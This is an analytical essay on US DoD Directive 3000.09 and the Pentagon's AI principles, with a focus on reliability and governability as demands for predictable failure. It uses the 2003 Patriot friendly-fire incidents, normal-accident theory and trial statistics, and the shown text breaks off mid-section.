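# DoD Directive 3000.09 and the "governable" AI principle as demands for predictable failure

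## Origins, scope and vocabulary of the directive and the AI principles

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that carry out part of an attack by themselves. (The Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The Department issued the directive in November 2012. In February 2020, it adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In January 2023, it replaced the directive with a revised version that makes those principles part of the policy on weapons.

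The 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* both open with the aim to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that nobody in command meant to hit. "Minimize" leaves room for some failures. Together with the principles on reliable and governable AI, the aim amounts to a demand for predictable failure, meaning that the people who field a system should know beforehand how often it is likely to go wrong, within what limits, and what chance they will have of stopping it. This is an interpretation, since the phrase "predictable failure" appears in neither the directive nor the principles, and some clauses fit it better than others.

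### What a directive is and whom it binds

A DoD directive is an internal order, not a statute. Deputy Secretaries of Defense approved both versions of Directive 3000.09, Ashton Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023. It binds every part of the Department, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations and the defense agencies. Its duties fall on officials, so they affect manufacturers indirectly, through the requirements the Department puts into contracts and test plans.

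The Department can also change or withdraw the policy without asking Congress. The 2012 directive required the Department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. Otherwise, it would expire in November 2022.

Still, a directive carries more weight than a memo. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, reviewed how closely Pentagon AI projects follow a set of "responsible AI" tenets from 2021. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described those tenets as a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The five principles of 2020 also began in a memorandum, signed by the Secretary of Defense, but the Department later wrote them into the 2023 directive, which gave them the standing of a directive for AI used in weapons.

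### From the 2012 directive to the 2026 update order

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, later annotated its successor clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He describes the core of the policy as guidance to the Department's components on what they must do when a weapon has autonomous functions. This matches the drafters' stated aims, which were to reduce attacks on the wrong target and to let program offices know which weapons could go through ordinary procurement and which first needed senior officials' approval.

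The Department amended *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) in May 2017. A note in the amended version describes the changes as administrative updates to titles and references. The amendment also removed the expiry clause, which the note does not mention.

The AI principles originated separately from the directive. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, proposed them in October 2019 after 15 months of consultation with industry, universities and the public. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five principles in February 2020, with some wording changes that matter for the governable principle. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, named the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, as the focal point for putting them into practice.

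The directive and the AI principles came together on January 25, 2023, when the Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09. Its press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the reissue to changes within the Department, changes in the world and the Department's rule that directives be renewed within set periods. Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text did not radically alter the old one, and for that reason criticized it as an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the directive seemed designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

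Horowitz is right about the central standard and the main definitions, which the Department did not change, but some of the smaller edits have consequences. The 2012 directive exempted certain defensive weapons from senior review only if they protected installations or vehicles with people in them. Scharre reads this as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as those people, who could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 directive drops that condition. The 2012 directive also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not start choosing targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 directive omits this requirement. A weapon designed to switch to its own targeting when communications fail still counts as having an autonomous mode, so it can still require senior review. But the deleted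 requirement was one of the few places where the policy specified what a weapon must do in a particular kind of failure.

In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give the Department 90 days to update the directive. No new text had become public by late 2026, so the 2023 directive remained the latest public version.

### Three kinds of weapon

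The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". One example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives into a transmitter when it finds one. The crew choose the area and the time of launch, but the Harpy selects which radar to attack.

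Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They can select and engage targets by themselves, but an operator can step in and end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre gives the example of the Aegis combat system, which defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles and has several modes with different degrees of autonomy. In a saturation attack, many missiles arrive at once and the crew may have too little time to approve each shot. They then supervise by watching the system and stopping it if something looks wrong.

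A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The American AMRAAM air-to-air missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses an enemy aircraft before firing, even though the missile switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight and nobody needs to steer it then.

The two main categories are less distinct than they sound. For homing missiles of this type, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that when the seeker turns on, the only objects in its view are the ones the operator chose. The classification therefore depends partly on the crew's habits, and a semi-autonomous missile can still hit the wrong aircraft. The word "intended" in the definition similarly makes the classification depend on more than the hardware. Tan (2026), in *The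 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons capable of fully autonomous operation enter service as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone.

Until 2023 it was unclear how large a "specific target group" could be. If the phrase could cover every tank of a given model, a missile that searches a whole province for such tanks would count as semi-autonomous. The 2023 directive rules out that reading by treating a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, as a specific target group. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

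### Human judgment, and no "human in the loop"

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, but many people believe it does, including some in the military. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes him in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* and says he is "simply wrong".

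The text supports CSIS's reading that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy clauses of either version. Both versions include a procedure by which senior officials can approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, which would be unnecessary if the policy banned them. Both also exempt some autonomous weapons from that approval, including supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles.

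The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department left this sentence unchanged in 2023, and Scharre points out that American diplomats have built their position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations around it. The directive does not define "appropriate", and the judgment may come well before the weapon fires. A commander who launches a weapon knowing what it attacks, how long it will search and over what area has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the weapon picks the individual target. To judge sensibly whether to launch it, the commander needs sound expectations about the weapon, including the mistakes it might make, so the standard depends on the directive's clauses about failure and testing.

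Official statements have helped keep the confusion going. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the Department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same article, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that the military had revised its targeting doctrine two months earlier, and that the new edition anticipates a possible need for "completely autonomous systems". The official may well have described current practice correctly, but practice can change without any change to the directive. The AI company Anthropic evidently saw this gap, since it asked for a contractual promise that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of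 AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The two sides would have had little to argue about on that point if the directive banned such weapons.

### What each text covers

The directive is about weapons, whether or not they use AI. It applies to their design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use, and to force of any kind, lethal or non-lethal. The 2023 directive leaves out:

- cyberspace capabilities
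- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone with no weapons on board
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The AI principles cover AI whether or not it is in a weapon. The Department of Defense announced in 2020 that they would apply to "both combat and non-combat functions", so they apply to an AI program that schedules aircraft repairs as well as one that guides a missile. The directive and the principles overlap only where a weapon contains AI. On the day of the directive's 2023 reissue, a Pentagon official said that some autonomous weapons will have no AI in them (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

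An autonomous weapon that homes on radar signals by fixed rules falls under the directive but not the AI principles. A cyberweapon that uses machine learning to navigate an enemy network is covered by the principles but not the directive. The same is true of software that analyzes surveillance images and suggests targets to a human staff, provided that it is not part of a weapon system. Such software can contribute to a strike on the wrong building, yet the directive's rules on testing and senior review do not apply to it. This gap matters because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way and, as KJZZ reports, the ten that the auditors examined include tools for processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

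### The five principles

The Department of Defense published each principle as a sentence of one or two clauses:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the Department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel understand the technology and how the Department developed it, with methods and data sources open to audit.
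- **Reliable:** AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness are subject to "testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life cycles".
- **Governable:** engineers give AI "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The last two principles, reliability and governability, bear most directly on failure. Reliability calls for testing a system within its stated uses so that users know in advance what to expect there. Governability applies when a deployed system does something unexpected and a person or an automated mechanism has to notice and shut it off. An image classifier with a well-measured error rate but no off switch, for example, would be reliable but hard to govern.

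The White House memorandum of June 2026 uses newer vocabulary, calling for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, which is close to the 2020 principle of reliability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". Shutting a system down would be one such action, although the definition does not mention it and the governable principle does.

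### What the testing terms mean

The directive repeatedly uses the terms "verification" and "validation." Verification checks whether engineers built a system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right one. For example, the specification for an armed drone boat might require it to cease fire when it leaves a marked zone. Verification establishes that the hardware and software do this. Validation assesses whether a marked zone is an adequate safeguard for the boat's mission, say in a strait full of fishing vessels. A boat that obeys the limit would pass verification but could still fail validation if the zone is full of civilians.

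Test and evaluation means running trials and measuring what happens. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still working on the design, often under controlled conditions. Operational tests simulate combat with ordinary crews, realistic surroundings and someone playing the enemy. The 2023 directive requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever the purchasing route. The trials have to address "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", because the directive recognizes jamming and decoys as causes of failure.

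The 2012 directive required testing measures to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires only that they "provide sufficient confidence" of it. Scharre rightly calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite series of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to make it fail.

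## What counts as a failure, and when a failure is predictable

Since testing cannot rule out failure, the Department of Defense's definition of failure matters. The glossary of the 2023 directive defines it as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The Department's open-ended list of possible causes includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

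The directive defines failure broadly. A missile that homes on a decoy has failed, even if every part of it worked and an engineer could fairly credit the enemy with a success. A radar has also failed if its crew switches it off because they mistakenly believe it is broken, since a "perceived" loss of function is enough.

Investigators often use a much narrower test than the directive's. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, notes that software usually counts as having failed only when the code does not meet its requirements. The Navy blamed the crew of the USS John McCain for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors, arguing that the ship's software had performed flawlessly. The directive's phrase "as intended or designed" makes that defense harder because it covers a system that meets its specification but does not do what people wanted.

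Most failures harm nobody, and the directive's stated aim concerns those that could lead to an unintended engagement. The 2023 glossary defines such an engagement as using force on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

Some lethal failures fall outside the directive's definition of an unintended engagement. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that a timing error in the Patriot's software had grown over a long period without a restart, until the system could no longer track missiles precisely. By the directive's definitions, this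 was a failure but not an unintended engagement, because the Patriot didn't hit anything it shouldn't have.

The 2012 directive defines failure in nearly the same words and lists the same causes. The Department of Defense changed more in the definition of unintended engagement, which in 2012 required force "resulting in damage" and mentioned only what human operators intended. A missile that narrowly misses an airliner is therefore an unintended engagement under the 2023 text but not under the 2012 text. The 2023 text also clearly covers a crew that deliberately fires on a vehicle its commander meant to spare.

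### Acceptable levels of unintended engagement

The 2023 entry for failure adds a proviso that is missing from the 2012 directive. It defines minimizing failure as reducing both the likelihood and the harm of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Without the proviso, a literal reader could argue that the safest weapon is one that never fires, even if that weapon is a ship's missile defense and the ship would sink without it.

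The proviso turns a minimum into a threshold, but the directive does not specify that threshold. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, so figures could exist for particular systems. Where they do not, the officials who approve a weapon must judge what is acceptable. The acceptable risk can also vary with the mission. A commander might accept a much higher risk of hitting a fishing boat while defending an aircraft carrier than on a routine patrol.

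The phrase "probability and consequences" refers to two quantities, and a weapon can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that over 1,000 missions system A fails once and attacks 20 wrong targets before anyone stops it. System B fails five times and attacks one wrong target each time. The expected number of wrong engagements per mission is the probability of failure multiplied by the number of wrong engagements in each failure:

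- System A: 0.001 × 20 = 0.02
- System B: 0.005 × 1 = 0.005

A fails a fifth as often as B but does four times as much harm overall. To reduce A's harm to B's level, engineers could cut its failures to one in 4,000 missions or give the crew a way to stop it after five wrong engagements. A would look better than B in a short trial, because at these rates it has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 missions without a failure, compared with about 61 percent for B.

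The 2012 directive was inconsistent about whether a weapon's design had to minimize both the probability and the consequences of failures. Its statement of purpose used the phrase "probability and consequences", but under its clauses on senior review, officials had to ensure that the design minimized the "probability or consequences" of failures. Read literally, a weapon could have satisfied those clauses with a low failure rate alone. The 2023 directive uses "and" in the review clauses too.

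The consequences of a failure depend largely on how long it can continue. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do before an operator corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead, its rate of fire, the number of shots it can take, its range and the delay before someone intervenes.

He compares three radar-hunting weapons that could use the same seeker, and so could share a fault that makes them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM, an American missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has a better chance of finding a wrong target, but like the HARM it can hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and repeat the mistake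 until it ran out of ammunition. Its errors could therefore do far more damage than the HARM's, even though the seeker is equally accurate on both.

### Frequency, extent and onset

A failure can be predictable in three separate senses. People can know in advance how often it will happen, how much harm it can do, or how they will notice that it has begun. A manufacturer that has measured the life of its light bulbs knows roughly how many will burn out in a year. A fuse limits an electrical fault to one circuit. The smell that suppliers add to natural gas lets people recognize a leak but doesn't make leaks rarer.

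The 2023 directive has clauses that correspond to each sense.

| What people know beforehand | Clauses that ask for it |
|---|---|
| Frequency: how often the system fails | Trials that give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated; thresholds of risk and reliability; testing within defined uses, under the reliable principle |
| Extent: how much harm a failure can do | Limits on the time and area of an engagement; a terminate-or-ask rule, under which a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or obtain operator input; the ability to disengage or deactivate, under the governable principle |
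| Onset: that a failure has begun | "Transparent feedback on system status"; monitoring for changes in environment, data and use; the ability to detect unintended consequences, under the governable principle |

Onset is the weakest of the three. A status display can show a fault only if the system registers one. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, the display will show a healthy system tracking an enemy missile. The monitoring clauses cover slower changes, such as a new operating environment that calls for further tests, and they do little to help a crew with seconds to decide. The governable principle remains, but it applies only to AI and does not define "unintended behavior".

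The directive assigns responsibility for how often weapons fail, although it puts no figure on "sufficient confidence" or "acceptable levels". One senior official is responsible for overseeing reliability thresholds, and another for evaluating whether weapons under his oversight have met the testing standards. Nobody is assigned to decide how quickly or dependably a crew should be able to tell that a failure has started.

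### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined the system's record in that war. Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft, although it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and the Board judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success".

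The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Scharre dates the loss to March 24, but the British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004) puts it on the night of March 22–23. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Identification friend or foe (IFF), which military aircraft use to identify themselves to friendly radars, should have exposed the mistake but did not. The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed both crew members.

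Commanders then had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire without a further human step. That precaution failed on April 2. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), written by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes what happened. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor turned on its seeker where the missile should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

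In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked onto his aircraft. Nobody died.

The first version of the directive came nine years later, but its definitions fit these events well. The IFF fault was a malfunction. The uncritical trust in the computer by the operator in the Tornado case and the battalion officer's misunderstanding of what "ready" would do were human error or faulty human-machine interaction. Interference, apparently from the Americans' own radars, was an unanticipated situation.

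The communications problems fit the directive's list of causes less neatly. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing called for better ways for air-defense controllers to talk directly to aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that the links needed to share data between air-defense systems were "simply not there". The directive lists "communications degradation", but these links were missing rather than degraded, so their absence counts as a cause only because the list is open-ended.

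The F/A-18 shootdown was an unintended engagement, since nobody had chosen the aircraft as a target. The Tornado shootdown is harder to classify, because an operator approved firing at that object, thinking it was a missile. The definition does not specify whether an engagement is intended whenever the operator meant to fire at the object, or only if the object was also what the operator thought it was. The second reading fits the policy better, because if approving a misidentified target made the engagement "intended", the directive's aim would not cover one of the main errors that clear displays and operator training can prevent. The radar lock on the F-16 was also a failure, although Patriot used no force.

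Patriot's failure rate depends on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and Army investigators called that 18 percent rate unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two shootdowns amount to roughly 0.005 percent of flights. The Board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot fire units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which puts the rate at about one in a million or lower. Because there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny error rate could make friendly aircraft a large share of what Patriot fired at.

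No one had put a bound on that frequency before the war, although IFF had performed badly in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Scharre notes that Patriot crews had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

Each failure did stay limited in extent, since neither shootdown led to a string of others. Scharre credits the operators, who quickly regained control once they saw that something was wrong. He argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times, because misclassification and poor IFF were likely to coincide again. In his summary, he puts humans "in the loop" for both engagements, but by his own account the second battery was in automatic mode, so it could fire without the crew's approval unless they stopped it.

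After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless Air Force controllers specifically authorized the shot. Hawley writes that this in essence "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The remedy was close to avoiding wrong engagements by not engaging at all, which the 2023 proviso says is not what minimizing failure means.

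Above all, the crews did not recognize that a failure had begun. In both cases the system reported that it was tracking a missile. An Army board of inquiry later recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. He is sympathetic to the crews, and the full investigation is not public, but even if the board was right, the evidence was not clear enough to prompt anyone to act in time.

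### Accidents that nobody can foresee

Some theorists doubt that complex systems can fail predictably. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody has identified. They are also tightly coupled, so a problem in one part spreads to the next before people can work out what is happening.

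Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure-relief valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

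Scharre applies Perrow's argument to weapons, where an enemy is also looking for interactions that the designers missed. His example is eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but the tests had not shown how it would affect the software. If Perrow is right, designers cannot reliably estimate how often accidents they have not imagined will happen, and operators may not recognize such an accident when it starts.

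The Patriot's history supports this only in part. Before the disaster at Dhahran, technical specialists knew about the timing error and had written a patch. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. *Machine Failing* concludes that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense. Hawley had warned of the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army team that investigated the 2003 failures later told him that it "predicted everything that happened".

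Hawley nevertheless calls such incidents normal accidents. This is consistent with his having foreseen them if he foresaw the type of accident and not the particular chain of events. The loss of the Tornado followed from known weaknesses. It is much harder to see how anyone could have predicted the combination of a false track, a misunderstood order and a jet in the seeker's path.

Good organizations can also make accidents much rarer without foreseeing each one. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then started SUBSAFE, a program of strict controls on design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts the model would transfer to autonomous weapons, since the submarine service is an unusual community even within the Navy. Hawley says Army units operating Patriot still fell short of that standard.

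A better reply is that people can limit the extent of a failure without knowing its cause. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, whether the cause is a faulty algorithm, a panic or a fraud. These breakers tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Similarly, a HARM flies for less than five minutes, so no fault can make it search for targets for two hours. Scharre himself concludes that because some failures will happen, weapons must "fail safe", by which he means that the damage must be kept small.

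This reply has limits, because safeguards can fail too. The relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device. A safeguard is therefore more trustworthy when it does not depend on the parts that may be failing. For example, a missile's fuel supply limits how long it can fly more reliably than a timer that runs on the same computer as the faulty software.

Limiting each weapon also does not limit the fleet as a whole. Human operators tend to make different mistakes, but identical weapons share the same software and can all make the same one. Fifty loitering munitions with one warhead each could hit 50 wrong targets without any munition exceeding its own limit. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the combined damage potential of all the weapons of one type in operation at once. Even a strict cap on numbers cannot make every failure small, since one wrong shot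 during a crisis could escalate the crisis.

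## The reliable principle and testing within defined uses

Where one wrong shot could do too much harm, commanders need evidence that wrong shots are rare as well as limits on the damage. The reliable principle sets out the evidence the Department expects for AI. A program office has to define the AI's uses, then test and assure it for those uses throughout the system's life.

If a drone boat's software recognizes enemy attack craft on camera, its defined use might be limited to three types of craft in open water, in daylight, at up to two kilometers. Testers would measure how often the software identifies them correctly under those conditions. Assurance is broader than testing because it can also draw on design reviews, mathematical proofs and the record of earlier versions.

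The principle requires AI to be "subject to" testing but doesn't set a score it must reach. Software that misses a third of the attack craft would satisfy the wording once someone had tested it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, adds that reliable AI generates "consistent and accurate outputs" and can withstand errors, but it doesn't specify how accurate the outputs must be.

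The principle also gives no assurance about how a system will perform outside its defined use. The boat's software might work well at night or might mistake ferries for attack craft, and the program would comply either way. This matters because people change how they use weapons. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other static targets, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews could work out the new technique themselves, but an autonomous weapon's performance in a new role depends entirely on its software.

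The 2023 directive deals with this problem more directly by requiring combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and certification. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its intended targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures go well beyond what officials approved before.

The directive also demands more than the principle by requiring weapons to function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries", who have no reason to stay within a defined use. If the boat recognizes attack craft by the shape of their hulls, the enemy can cover the hulls with tarpaulins. A program office could add "including craft under tarpaulins" to the defined use, but it can't list tricks that the enemy will invent only after encountering the boat. The directive limits the demand to "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but testers still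 have to guess what an enemy could practically do.

### What Section 3 of the directive requires

Section 3 of the 2023 directive contains its detailed rules on testing. The section's opening sentence keeps the strict word "ensure" from the 2012 version, although the Department softened that word in the policy section.

Testing has to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Manual 5000.101 defines emergent behavior as unexpected patterns that arise when simple components interact. Suppose two drones each follow one rule to keep 200 meters apart and another to keep the target in view. Each rule passes its own test, yet together they might push one drone out of its permitted zone. Testers can't list such effects in advance, but they can find them by running the whole system on random inputs and recording anything odd.

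The software must also withstand cyberattack in repeated tests, and any AI must prove robust "according to design requirements". The second test is only as strict as those requirements, so if they don't cover fog, the AI can pass without anyone testing it in fog.

Section 3 mainly covers changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests. The service that owns the weapon must test later modifications to make sure they have not degraded "critical safety features", using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the Department reduced in 2025, largely determines how much retesting follows.

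### Operating states and the transition matrix

The retesting rules use two technical terms. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". This could be a single label, such as "searching", or a list of values for mode, altitude, fuel and radio link. A state transition matrix is a table showing which states the system can move between.

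An imaginary attack drone has four states. It waits in standby, searches for a target, attacks, or aborts by flying to an empty area and disarming itself. In the matrix below, a 1 means that the drone can go from the state on the left to the state at the top in one step, or stay put if the two states are the same, and a 0 means that it can't.

| From / to | Standby | Search | Attack | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
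| Standby | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Much of the drone's safety comes from the transitions it can't make. It can't go straight from standby to attack, and once it has aborted, it can't switch to any other state.

Suppose an update lets the drone resume its search if a lost radio link comes back after an abort. The matrix entry from abort to search changes from 0 to 1. The update adds no states and doesn't change how the drone searches or attacks. But it creates a route from abort through search to attack, so a crew who had learned that an aborted drone is harmless would now be wrong. Engineers can find such routes by squaring the matrix, which counts the two-step routes between states. In the squared matrix, the entry from abort to attack changes from 0 to 1 after the update.

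This is why the directive has separate rules for states and transitions. Each new or revised state gets "appropriate and tailored" tests, while changes to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Because the directive says "may", the Director decides when a change is big enough to require them. The two rules overlap, because a fifth state would also add a row and a column to the matrix, taking it from 16 entries to 25.

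A matrix records which moves are possible, but not whether a particular move is justified. A drone that mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one and goes from search to attack has still made a permitted move. The matrix also grows very quickly. A weapon with ten yes-or-no status variables can have 1,024 states, and so more than a million entries, and a neural network has far more than ten internal values.

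### Monitoring and reprogramming

Old test results can become unreliable even without a software update. Section 3 requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's design or environment that call for more tests. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that the monitoring also covers changes in data inputs and use. A heat-seeking classifier trained on European winters may do badly in a desert where the rocks are as hot as engines. A replacement camera could change the classifier's input data, and a move from guarding ships to guarding harbors would change its use.

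The Department wants quick repairs for problems that the tests miss. Tests of weapons with AI must confirm that the autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Weapons that go through senior review must meet a similar requirement before fielding, whether or not they contain AI. Their reprogramming must be fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" that come to light later, which amounts to an admission that the tests will miss some bad behavior.

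Reprogramming can stop a failure from recurring, but only after somebody notices the failure and the fix reaches the units. The patch for the Patriot's timing error, for example, existed before the disaster at Dhahran but had not reached the battery there. The directive sets no specific deadline, and it is unclear whether "rapidly" covers delivering the fix.

Speed also conflicts with the retesting rules. If engineers can retrain a classifier overnight, they can produce new versions much faster than anyone can field-test them. According to AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Department's January 2026 AI strategy refers to both continuous testing and rapid model updates. The two are compatible only if most of the testing is automatic.

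### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set that chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

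The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result, called the 95 percent upper bound, is about 1 in 100 after 300 clean trials. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 2,995 by the exact formula.

The 95 percent means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass all 3,000 trials at most about 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

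Even a weapon that fails on average once in 3,000 trials, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700. At ten live trials a day, that would take well over a year, and realistic trials are expensive if the weapon destroys itself when it attacks.

Live trials are impractical for rarer failures. Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 was about one in a million possible observations. To demonstrate a rate that low in advance, the Army would have needed about three million observations without a friendly-fire incident.

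Prior evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. The Department of Defense recommends doing this with Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with existing knowledge. If design analysis and earlier tests are worth 1,000 clean trials, another 2,000 or so are enough. But then a third of the case depends on the judgment that the earlier evidence was worth that many.

### How an enemy or an update breaks the assumptions

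War undermines the formula's assumptions that conditions stay the same and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the chance of failure in another.

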